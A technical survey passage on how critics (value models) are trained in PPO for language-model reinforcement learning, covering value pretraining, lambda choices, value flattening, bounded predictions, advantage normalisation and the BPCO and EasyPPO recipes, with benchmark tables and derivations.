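Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to what a reward model learns. It is trained to score only complete responses, so it doesn't learn what an unfinished response is worth, and it tends to score early text low because the text is incomplete. A critic copied from it therefore predicts too low a value at the start and higher values as the response goes on. If the true chance of success is 0.5 throughout but the critic's prediction climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, almost every token appears to have improved the response. Yuan and colleagues measured the advantages and found that those of earlier tokens were biased further upwards.

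They conclude that this bias makes the actor prefer short responses. An error that depends only on the text so far would not cause this by itself, because it cancels out of the average update, just as a baseline does. But with λ at 0.95, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions after the token. If the critic scores text higher the more finished it looks, a token that moves the response towards a conclusion gets more credit than one that starts another line of reasoning. This is probably why the responses became shorter.

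Their fix, value pretraining, freezes the actor and trains the critic on the actual returns of the actor's responses. The actor starts to learn only once the critic's loss and explained variance level off. The loss fell in two stages. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of predictions and then, more slowly, which tokens help. Stopping after the first stage would lose much of the benefit. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

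The same idea works for agents. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, sometimes over more than 300 tool calls. The reward was the number of automatic tests passed, divided by 20. The actor made one attempt at each task per step, so the critic was the only source of a baseline. To warm up the critic, the team trained it with an actor for one pass through about 14,600 other tasks, then kept the critic and discarded the actor.

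In the main run, the critic's explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without the warm-up, it began at −33.6, so the critic's predictions gave the advantages almost 35 times the variance of the returns. It was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. In both of their games, training the critic alone for 200 steps made the actor learn faster and more steadily. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on tool use, also warmed up its critics, which reached 0.79 and 0.76 on held-out data for models with 7 and 3 billion parameters.

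A critic can also be wrong because it learns too slowly to track changes in the actor. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's, and explained variance went from −39 to +0.11. But the actor's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and their tests were limiting progress. If the actor gets zero on every attempt at most hard tasks, a critic that correctly predicts zero gives it no signal to learn from. Rewarding each passed test gave the actor credit for partial progress. With this reward and the warmed-up critic, the final model solved 64.0% of the tasks in a terminal benchmark, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning.

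### A final reward that fades

Even a well-initialised critic can predict poorly if its training targets contain too little of the final reward. When the only reward comes at the end, each target is a weighted average of the critic's own later predictions and the final reward, and the final reward's weight shrinks by a factor of λ with every token of distance. With λ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00004, the same reduction that a discount of 0.99 would cause. With λ at 0.95, the weight is many orders of magnitude smaller.

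With λ at 0.95, training moves an early prediction mostly towards the critic's own predictions for roughly the next 20 tokens, whether or not those are right. If the critic fitted every target exactly and learned about each position separately, information about the final reward would take around 50 rounds of training to travel back 1,000 tokens. A neural network generalises between positions, so it may learn faster, but generalising can also spread errors.

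Yuan and colleagues therefore used a separate λ for the actor and the critic. They set the critic's λ to 1, so that every target was the actual return, and kept the actor's at 0.95 to reduce the noise in its updates. They reasoned that regression can average out noisy targets, whereas noise harms policy updates more. They also argued that training the critic with a different λ adds no bias to the actor's update. The mismatch itself adds none, but because the actor's λ is below 1, any errors in the critic's later predictions still bias the update.

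With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8%, and PPO with both repairs 41.9%. With a limit of about 16,000, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Holding the critic's λ at 1, Yuan and colleagues also varied the actor's:

| Actor's λ | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

Ahmadian and colleagues had instead found that a λ of 1 was best for short replies judged by a preference model. The pretrained critic may have made bootstrapping safer here, and longer responses leave more noise to remove. But the question is unsettled, since T1's developers set λ to 1 for both models.

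The paper gives the same score, 29.4%, for a version without separate lambdas. That version probably used a λ of 1 for both models, in which case it shows the cost of noisy actor updates and not of fading rewards. Better evidence on fading comes from a follow-up by the same company. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the actor's λ depend on the length of the response, L:

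λ = 1 − 1 / (αL)

The weights that GAE puts on successive residuals, 1 + λ + λ² + …, add up to about 1 / (1 − λ). Setting this total equal to αL gives the formula. The total works as a rough measure of how many tokens ahead the estimate looks, and with α at 0.05, it is always 5% of the response:

| Response length (tokens) | λ | Total weight on residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
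| 2,000 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

This carries almost none of the final reward back to the first token. At any response length, the last residual reaches the start with a weight of roughly e^−20, or about two billionths. Early tokens still get their credit almost entirely from the critic's predictions, so the method depends on a critic that has learned from full returns.

VAPO combined seven changes to PPO, and Yue and colleagues removed them one at a time. The scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts. DAPO is a critic-free method derived from GRPO.

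| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without one of the other four changes | 46 to 55 |

Without value pretraining, the responses collapsed as they had under ordinary PPO. The three largest drops in score came from removing the three repairs to the critic and its advantages, but the effects overlap, since all seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the gap between PPO and VAPO. The full method scored between 60 and 61 in three repeated runs and did not crash. It matched DAPO's score with 60% of the training steps.

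### Predictions that stay flat

A critic can predict the outcome of a whole response fairly well and still miss the step that decided it. Li, Yan and colleagues call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026). They stopped 64 mathematical solutions at 19 points each and had the same actor complete each fragment 128 to 256 times. The share of correct completions is a good estimate of the true chance of success from that point. This chance often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction barely moved.

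*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example. In one case of a problem, an actor correctly worked out that sin²x = 0, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The actor's chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over many responses, the critic got the direction of such changes right 50.34% of the time early in training, which is about chance, and 45.91% of the time at the end.

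One cause may lie in the critic's loss. When λ is 1, every token in a response has the same target, the final reward R. Write vₜ for the prediction at token t and v̄ for the average prediction over the response. Each error then splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (v̄ − R) + (vₜ − v̄)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the tokens produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero by definition, which leaves

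average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right is the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any variation. With R = 1 and predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, the left side is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. On the right, the average prediction is 0.5, which gives 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Predicting 0.5 both times would give a lower loss, 0.25, even if 0.2 and 0.8 were the correct probabilities.

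This does not change the ideal prediction. For a state with a true success rate of q, the expected loss is (v − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when v equals q. Suppose a quarter of the responses that start at 0.2 reach a state with a value of 0.8, and the rest reach one with a value of 0. A critic that predicts all three values correctly has an average loss of 0.10, while the best flat critic, which always predicts 0.2, has a loss of 0.16. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would therefore favour the accurate critic. Flattening happens because data is finite and models are imperfect. A single response contains one outcome, repeated at every token, so only comparisons with other responses can show which step mattered.

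Li and colleagues also point to the similarity between neighbouring states, which differ by one token and so push the critic's parameters in almost the same direction. Thousands of these near-identical updates can make nearby predictions more alike. In their PPO run, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones as training went on, but its predictions varied less within each response. With λ at 1, a critic that predicts the same value at every token of a response is still a valid baseline, but it helps the actor little more than a single baseline for each prompt would.

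The proposed fix, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the actor's training does not change. At the three main points, the squared error of the predictions within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21%, respectively. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

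| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.60 | 48.50 |
| GRPO | 39.26 | 47.91 |
| SP³O | 45.57 | 50.51 |

The gain is large for the smaller model, where PPO had done worse than GRPO, and modest for the larger one. The evidence that sparse training works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. The loss identity holds regardless of the number of points, so sparse training applies the variance penalty to fewer predictions but does not remove it. The placement of the points also matters. With three random points, the smaller model reached only 36.59% accuracy, slightly below ordinary PPO. Removing the extra point near the end of long responses lowered its accuracy only to 44.10%, but raised the rate of repetitive output from 1.12% to 18.33%.

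Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic instead. If the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule says how one token should change the odds of success:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If a token is four times as common in continuations that succeed as in those that fail, it multiplies the odds of success by four. A 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes 50%. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes.

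With the new critic, mathematics scores were 7.0 points higher than with PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter one. But in a test with a fixed actor, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Its accuracy was 53.94% when Wang and colleagues counted only changes that stood out clearly from the sampling noise. Such a small improvement in accuracy seems unlikely to explain such large gains, so the new critic may be helping in some other way.

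### Too little computation for one prediction

Even a well-trained critic may predict wrongly if the task is too hard for that kind of model. An ordinary critic reads the text and produces a number in one forward pass, meaning one pass through a fixed number of layers. But to judge a half-finished proof, it may have to check the steps so far, work out what remains and estimate whether this particular actor can finish. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can take more sequential steps than one forward pass allows.

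One explanation comes from complexity theory. A transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can handle. The class P contains every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, including some that seem to need long chains of dependent steps. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, a critic built on such a transformer can't compute those values exactly, however wide its layers. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit, because each new token brings another forward pass that can build on the last.

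The theorem covers exact answers to specially constructed problems, but a useful critic only has to be roughly right about ordinary ones, so Shan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They froze an 8-billion-parameter actor and trained one-pass critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success at mathematics, repeating the training ten times for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between runs. This fits the theory, although other causes, such as value flattening, could also explain it. The result also suggests that a small critic may be almost as accurate as a large one.

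Their alternative, GenAC, is a critic that reasons in text. It reads the problem, the partial solution, the actor's size and the actor's recent average reward, and writes an assessment of about 300 tokens. It then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the training program divides by 10. The critic first imitates assessments written by GPT-5, then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − (R − v)²

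where R is the actual outcome and v the prediction. A prediction of 0.6 earns 0.84 if the actor succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. On average, the best policy is to report the true probability.

Larger versions of these critics were more accurate. The reasoning critic also had a lower mean squared error than a one-pass critic, at 0.0531 compared with 0.0666 on problems like those in training, and 0.0249 compared with 0.0524 on the 2024 AIME. Given two possible next passages, the reasoning critic picked the better one 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the one-pass critic. Given eight, it picked the best one 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the one-pass critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

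The benefit to the actor was much smaller. After 200 training steps, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% with the reasoning critic, 50.39% with a pretrained one-pass critic and 50.22% with GRPO. Two more runs with the one-pass critic reached 51.23% and 50.93%. The reasoning critic was run only once, and it beat the best one-pass run by 0.67 points. GenAC also needed about 2.1 times as much computation per step as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. The team did not try to minimise this computation, and estimates that scoring fewer passages would reduce it considerably.

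A model needs more than reasoning ability to be a good critic. Without training for this task, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. When the prompt left out the facts about the actor, GPT-5's error rose to 0.164. A strong model can often tell whether a solution is on the right track, but the value also depends on how likely a particular, weaker model is to finish it.

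Extra information about the problem can also improve a critic's predictions. In 2016, Bahdanau and colleagues let their critic see the correct translation, and *Le Critique* similarly gives privileged information to the critic of a large language model. This critic explained more of the variance in returns than an ordinary one in every environment tested. The actor's reward also improved most on Sudoku, where the gain in explained variance was largest.

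## How do actor and critic updates destabilise each other?

Each update to the actor changes what the critic should predict, and each update to the critic changes the advantages used to train the actor. An error in one model can therefore cause errors in the other, which then feed back into the first. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO as such a feedback loop. Two experimental studies from the same year tested what keeps training stable by changing one part of it at a time.

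### The feedback loop

Suppose the critic overrates unfinished solutions that restate the problem at length. With λ below 1, tokens that lead into a restatement get undeserved credit, so the actor produces more restatements in the next batch. The actor may also have changed how it finishes such solutions, which would change their true value. The undeserved credit disappears if the critic learns the new value quickly, but if the actor changes faster than the critic can follow, the error keeps reinforcing restatement.

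In Su and colleagues' analysis, with no discounting, the strength of this coupling is proportional to

(η / β)² × (1 − λ^(H−1))²

where η is the actor's step size, β the critic's, and H the number of tokens in a response. Doubling the critic's step size cuts the coupling to a quarter. The second factor depends on how much weight GAE puts on the critic's later predictions. It is zero when λ is 1, because the critic then serves only as a baseline and its errors cancel on average. With λ at 0.99, the term inside the brackets is 0.63 for a response of 100 tokens and more than 0.9999 for one of 1,000. On long responses, a λ that looks close to 1 can still leave the coupling at nearly full strength.

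Su and colleagues prove that training stays under control if the coupling is weak enough, but not that it fails otherwise. They also assume a critic that can represent the true values, and their guarantees do not cover neural networks in general. Their result can be used to decide which way to adjust the settings, but not to choose a specific learning rate. An older analysis, *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020), also finds that the actor's drift accounts for most of the critic's error unless the actor moves much more slowly than the critic.

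Larger batches average out the noise in policy updates, but a biased critic can still make the average update point in the wrong direction. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely an update aligns with the true policy gradient. If the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient is 0.8, increasing the batch size will not raise it.

Setting λ to 1 removes this bias only while the actor being trained is the same one that generated the responses. Reusing a batch for several updates introduces other errors. The critic affects these too, because the sign of an advantage determines which side of PPO's clip applies. In a toy task with eight steps and 64 updates per batch, Su and colleagues found that this interaction caused almost five times as much distortion with a slow critic as with a fast one.

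### A test that sound training should pass

To find the causes of instability, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 deliberately easy mathematics problems, which it could already solve at least some of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model is capable enough and the rewards are informative, so if a training recipe fails to bring the training reward close to 1, the fault lies in the optimisation.

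Each run lasted 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, or roughly 1,050 responses per problem. The actor made four updates per iteration, and the critic's learning rate was ten times the actor's. The model could easily overfit with so much repetition, so the team also tracked its accuracy on the 2025 AIME. They began with ordinary PPO, setting λ to 1 for both the actor and the critic, then changed one component at a time.

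With ordinary PPO, the reward rose at first and then collapsed. Replacing PPO's clip with the one from divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) made training stable.

### Limiting the change in probability

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed DPPO in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* because PPO's clip treats rare and common tokens so differently. PPO clips a rise in a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 because the ratio is 100, although less than one percentage point of probability has moved. It doesn't clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19 points to other tokens, because the ratio of 0.81 is within its usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

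DPPO limits the change in probability itself:

| π(aₜ | sₜ) − π_old(aₜ | sₜ) | ≤ δ

DPPO sets a limit of δ on how far a token's probability should move from its old value, π_old. Like PPO's clip, the limit blocks only updates that would push the probability further out of range. Dividing by π_old turns the limit into a clip on the probability ratio with a width of δ / π_old. If δ is 0.1, a token at 99% can fall to 89% before DPPO stops pushing it down, while a token at 1% can rise to 11%, an elevenfold increase. Because π_old is at most 1, the width is at least δ, so DPPO restrains common tokens more tightly than PPO only if its δ is smaller than PPO's ε.

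The DPPO study used the same 1,460 problems, without a critic. Methods that did not limit the update collapsed even at very low learning rates. A PPO variant that measured the ratio against recomputed probabilities, instead of those from the time of sampling, also collapsed. These probabilities can differ because the generation software and the training software give slightly different results from identical parameters.

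Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise an unlimited method. It was enough to block updates that had a negative advantage and had already lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. The researchers suspect that heavily penalising a token the model considers likely damages what it already knows.

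These results weaken the case that the critic caused PPO's collapse in the first step of the later study. With λ at 1, the critic's errors should mostly have cancelled, and similar collapses happened with no critic. Some of the instability attributed to critics may come from the limit on the actor.

DPPO also has some support from preference training, where it raised the reward faster and further than GRPO for two chat models, using a learned reward model and no critic. Its main weakness may be that it drops the gradient of a token that has moved too far. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced this cut-off with a weight that declines steadily as the token moves. With δ at 0.2, a token that has moved 0.1 in the direction of its update keeps half its gradient, one that has moved 0.2 keeps none, and one that has moved 0.3 is pulled back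 at half strength. They report more stable and efficient training.

### Keeping predictions within the possible range

DPPO became unstable again when Qi, Zhou and Lee lowered λ to 0.99. The only change was that the actor's advantages now included the critic's later predictions, so the critic contributed to the instability. The team kept this setting for the next steps as a stress test.

The critic, like most, ended in a linear layer that could output any number. The rewards were all 0 or 1, so a correct value had to lie between 0 and 1, but the critic's predictions went well outside that range. If the critic predicts 0.5 before a token and 3 after it, the residual is 2.5, although no token can change the true chance of success by more than 1. With λ below 1, the actor learns from that error.

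The remedy was to pass the layer's output, z, through an arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × ( 1/2 + arctan(z) / π )

Here π is the number 3.14159…, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, outputs of 0, 1 and 10 become predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.97. With this change, the training reward approached 1 even at the λ at which training had been unstable. A bounded critic can still be wrong, but its error on any state can't exceed the range of the rewards.

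### A critic that agrees with itself

At this stage the critic's training targets were still based partly on its own predictions. Its explained variance against those targets quickly approached the maximum of 1, but the actor's training was less stable than it later became.

Suppose the critic predicts the same value v throughout a response that earns a final reward of R. With k tokens still to come after the current one, the target is

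v + λᵏ (R − v)

With λ at 0.99 and 500 tokens to come, λ⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066. If the critic predicts 0.9 and the response fails, the target is 0.894. The prediction is 0.9 too high, but the target lowers it by only 0.006.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 for half the responses and 0.1 for the other half, but half of each group succeed. At 500 tokens from the end, its explained variance is about 0.9999 against the targets. Against the actual rewards, it is 1 − 0.41/0.25 = −0.64, which is worse than predicting a constant.

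Qi and colleagues followed Yuan and colleagues in using separate λ values for the actor and critic. They trained the critic on the observed reward and kept λ at 0.99 for the actor. The reward then rose faster and more steadily, and the explained variance fell to a believable level. The explained variance that Yang and colleagues reported for their terminal agent is not inflated in this way, because they set λ to 1 throughout. However, Li and colleagues found value flattening in critics trained on observed rewards.

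### Why normalising advantages can amplify noise

Before updating the actor, many PPO implementations subtract the mean from the advantages in each batch and divide by their standard deviation, so the advantages have the same spread in every batch.

Normalising advantages can amplify the critic's errors when the actor has little left to learn. Suppose every response in a batch is correct, and the critic predicts 0.97 for half of them and 0.99 for the rest. With λ at 1, the advantages are 0.03 and 0.01, which are appropriately small. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so normalisation turns them into +1 and −1. Half of the correct responses now get a strong negative advantage, only because the critic's predictions differed slightly. Normalisation also produces +1 and −1 in a batch where half the responses are wrong and the critic predicts 0.5 for all of them, so the actor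 would learn as strongly from the critic's noise as from real mistakes.

In the 1,460-problem test, the normalised advantages grew as the actor approached a perfect score, while the raw advantages stayed small. Removing normalisation barely changed the training reward but improved accuracy on the AIME, so it reduced overfitting rather than helping a failing run recover.

Other evidence on normalisation is mixed. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that dropping the standard deviation made training more stable when rewards were nearly all alike, as on easy problems, and made little difference otherwise. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference between several kinds of normalisation in GRPO. Wei and colleagues normalised advantages over each batch in their PPO runs, and those runs still generally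 beat GRPO when batches were small.

The effect of removing advantage normalisation also depends on the optimiser. Wei and colleagues point out that the common optimiser AdamW makes the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. If all the raw advantages shrink together, AdamW will tend to restore the step size over time. Removing normalisation would then help mainly by keeping the signs of the advantages and by stopping a single uninformative batch from counting as much as an informative one.

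### Giving the critic the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so it can receive information that the actor will never have. Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answer to each problem. This does not bias the baseline, because the answer is fixed before the actor picks any token. Wei and colleagues state the general condition that the extra information must be independent of the next token, given the text so far.

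When the critic had the answer, it explained more of the variance and the training reward rose faster. AIME accuracy also rose faster but peaked earlier, a sign that the actor overfitted sooner to the small set of problems.

The final step made the actor's λ depend on response length, as in VAPO, but with α at 0.4 instead of 0.05. About 8% of the final residual then reaches the first token, compared with two billionths in VAPO. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy peaked early and then declined. A λ of 1 avoided this decline but learned more slowly, and the length-dependent version fell between the two. Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) combines all these changes, with the reference answer as an option.

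### BPCO on larger tasks

Passing an easy test does not show that a method is useful. Qi and colleagues next trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, which used 16 responses per prompt, and with a strong critic-based baseline. This baseline already had separate lambdas and a length-dependent λ, but it had unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. All three methods used DPPO's clip and the same number of responses per iteration. BPCO used only one response per prompt, so it covered 16 times as many prompts in each iteration as Dr. GRPO.

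BPCO reached a higher training reward and higher AIME accuracy than both. Removing the bound on the critic's predictions slowed learning and lowered accuracy. Restoring normalisation did only modest harm, perhaps because this model was still far from a perfect score. Giving the critic the reference answer helped, and overfitting was not yet a problem on this larger dataset. Official solutions helped a little, although they were available for only about 7,300 of the problems.

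The researchers also trained the base and post-trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems. BPCO roughly matched Dr. GRPO on the base version and beat it on the post-trained version, where the critic-based baseline stopped improving on the AIME after the first 100 steps. The comparisons used the same number of responses for each method but did not adjust for the extra computation and memory that a critic needs.

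### Responses that run out of space

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found another way for the critic to mislead the actor. Training programs cut off responses that exceed a length limit. A truncated response usually earns a low reward even if its reasoning was sound, so many critic-free methods leave such responses out of the update. Leaving them out of the critic's training as well changes what the actor learns to do.

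Take one prompt and treat each response y as a single action. Let F be the event that the response finishes, and p its probability. The average reward among finished responses is

E(R | F) = (1/p) Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum covers finished responses only. Changing the actor changes both the sum and p, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E(R | F) = (1/p) Σ R(y) ∇π(y) − E(R | F) ∇p / p

Since p is the sum of π(y) over the same responses, ∇p is the sum of ∇π(y), and the two parts combine into

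∇E(R | F) = (1/p) Σ ( R(y) − E(R | F) ) ∇π(y)

Finally, ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y), and π(y)/p is the probability of y among finished responses. This gives

∇E(R | F) = E( (R − E(R | F)) ∇ log π(y) | F )

The right-hand side is the average actor update when training excludes truncated responses and the critic predicts E(R | F), as it learns to do when trained only on finished responses. The actor therefore maximises its expected reward given that the response finishes, and the objective does not reward finishing.

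Suppose truncated responses receive a reward of 0, and the actor finishes 90% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.5 for those it finishes. Its overall average is then 0.45. If it switches to longer responses that finish only half the time but average 0.7 when they do, the overall average drops to 0.35. Training that filters out truncated responses would still favour the switch, because the average among finished responses rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

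Zhou and colleagues instead drop truncated responses from the actor's update but keep them in the critic's training. The critic then predicts the overall average, E(R), and the update becomes

∇E(R | F) + ( E(R | F) − E(R) ) ∇ log p

The new term pushes the actor to finish more often whenever finished responses receive more reward than the average. In the example, its weight is 0.05 when the actor finishes 90% of the time and 0.35 when it finishes half the time, so the push gets stronger as more responses are truncated. The derivation assumes an accurate critic and one decision per response, so the equality may not hold exactly when advantages are computed token by token.

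The experiment matched the prediction. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 open-ended coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered both the actor's and the critic's updates, the reward among finished responses rose while the share of truncated responses approached 100%. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor's updates gave the highest reward overall, but the share of truncated responses still spiked and the reward fell near step 160. On mathematics, a run with the actor-only filter eventually collapsed, so filtering alone was not enough to prevent collapse.

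### When noisy prompts dominate the critic

The remaining instability led Zhou and colleagues to the critic's gradients. For a linear output layer on top of features h(s), the average squared size of the gradient at a prompt s is

‖h(s)‖² × [ ( V(s) − E(R | s) )² + Var(R | s) ]

The first term in the brackets is the critic's prediction error. The second is return noise, the variation in reward between responses to the same prompt. Improving the critic reduces only the first term, so noise makes up more of the critic's gradient.

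If the critic is off by 0.1 on two prompts, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one and 0.5 on the other, the bracketed sums are 0.0125 and 0.26. The noisier prompt's typical gradient is about 4.6 times as large, although the critic's error is the same on both. When the team examined 512 responses at each of three points in coding training, prompts with more variable rewards tended to produce larger gradients, and the pattern strengthened as training went on.

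EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. In the example, the sums become 5 and 1.04, so the prompt with the clearer error counts for more. Once the predictions are exact, both sums are 1. The weighting does not change the best prediction for any prompt, whereas GRPO changes what the actor maximises when it divides the actor's advantages by a standard deviation. A minimum divisor stops prompts with identical rewards from getting unlimited weight.

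The third change concerns gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient vector longer than a maximum, c. One extreme response can trigger clipping and so shrink the contribution of every other response in its minibatch. If a batch of B responses is split into minibatches of m, one response can change the clipped gradient, averaged across minibatches, by at most 2c × m/B. For a batch of 512, that limit is 2c with a single minibatch and 0.5c with four minibatches of 128. But the gradient of each smaller minibatch has four times the variance of the full-batch gradient, because it averages over fewer responses.

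Zhou and colleagues chose four minibatches as a compromise. Without the new weighting, training on the coding task collapsed lastingly with four minibatches, while with one the actor recovered from a drop. Both settings were stable with the weighting. More minibatches brought the critic's explained variance above zero sooner, but it was later highest with four or eight.

### What EasyPPO gained

The main comparison covered open-ended coding, competition mathematics and answering questions with a search engine. The table gives each method's best validation score on a scale of 0 to 100. HL-Gauss PPO uses a critic that predicts a probability for each of many value ranges.

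| Method | Coding (FrontierCS) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Search (Search-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's best scores beat PPO's by 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points. These are single runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance, particularly the smaller ones. After reaching their best scores on the search task, PPO, VAPO and PPO with actor-only filtering fell to nearly zero accuracy, while EasyPPO kept its gains. Someone who saved the best PPO checkpoint would have ended up only a few points behind EasyPPO, but would have had to notice the collapse.

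To check stability, Zhou and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with three different critic initialisations. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs of PPO with actor-only filtering did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two collapses placed at random among six runs would both fall in the actor-only group one time in five.

The critic's explained variance was not a reliable sign of how well the actor was doing. On the coding task, HL-Gauss PPO's explained variance came close to 1 only after its actor had collapsed, perhaps because returns are easy to predict when responses are uniformly bad. On the search task, it stayed positive while the actor's performance declined.

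### Where the two recipes differ

BPCO and EasyPPO both train the critic on observed rewards, but they differ in most other respects.

| | BPCO | EasyPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 16 or 32 |
| Actor updates per batch | 4 in the 1,460-problem test | 1 |
| Limit on the actor | Change in probability (DPPO) | Ordinary PPO clip, plus a small KL penalty |
| Actor's λ | Depends on length | 1 |
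| Critic's predictions | Bounded to the reward range | Unbounded |
| Critic's loss | Same weight for every prompt | Less weight for noisier prompts |

Some of these differences explain one another. EasyPPO updates its actor once per batch, when the probability ratios are still close to 1, so a better clip helps it little. It also sets λ to 1, which keeps an impossible prediction later in a response out of the advantages of earlier tokens, so a bound on the critic matters less. Both protections matter more for BPCO because it bootstraps and, in the 1,460-problem test, it split each batch across four actor updates, so the later updates used responses from a slightly older actor.

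EasyPPO needs a group of responses to each prompt to estimate how noisy that prompt is. This removes one of the main advantages of using a critic, because a group could supply a baseline without one. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the noise in advance and updating the estimate during training, but they did not test this. Neither study compared its method with the other's.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. The experiment closest to preference training in either study tested BPCO on open-ended prompts, with a 4-billion-parameter judge model scoring each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. BPCO learned faster than both alternatives, although Dr. GRPO eventually reached a similar reward. Showing the rubric to the critic improved the critic's predictions but did not improve the actor.

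A rubric score has a known minimum and maximum, but a reward model trained on human comparisons can output any number, and per-token KL penalties widen the range of possible returns further. BPCO would need an artificial limit to bound the critic in that setting, and neither study tested one.

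## Which approach learns more from the same number of responses?

An actor trained with a critic can learn from a single response to each prompt. BPCO did this and beat Dr. GRPO, which used sixteen responses per prompt, on mathematics. Whether this is more efficient depends on the measure, because researchers use "efficiency" for at least five quantities: the number of responses the actor generates, the number of distinct prompts they cover, the number of updates to the actor, the hours of training and the memory needed.

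Two methods can use the same number of responses but different numbers of prompts. With 128 responses per update, a method that samples eight responses per prompt covers 16 prompts, while one that samples a single response per prompt covers 128.

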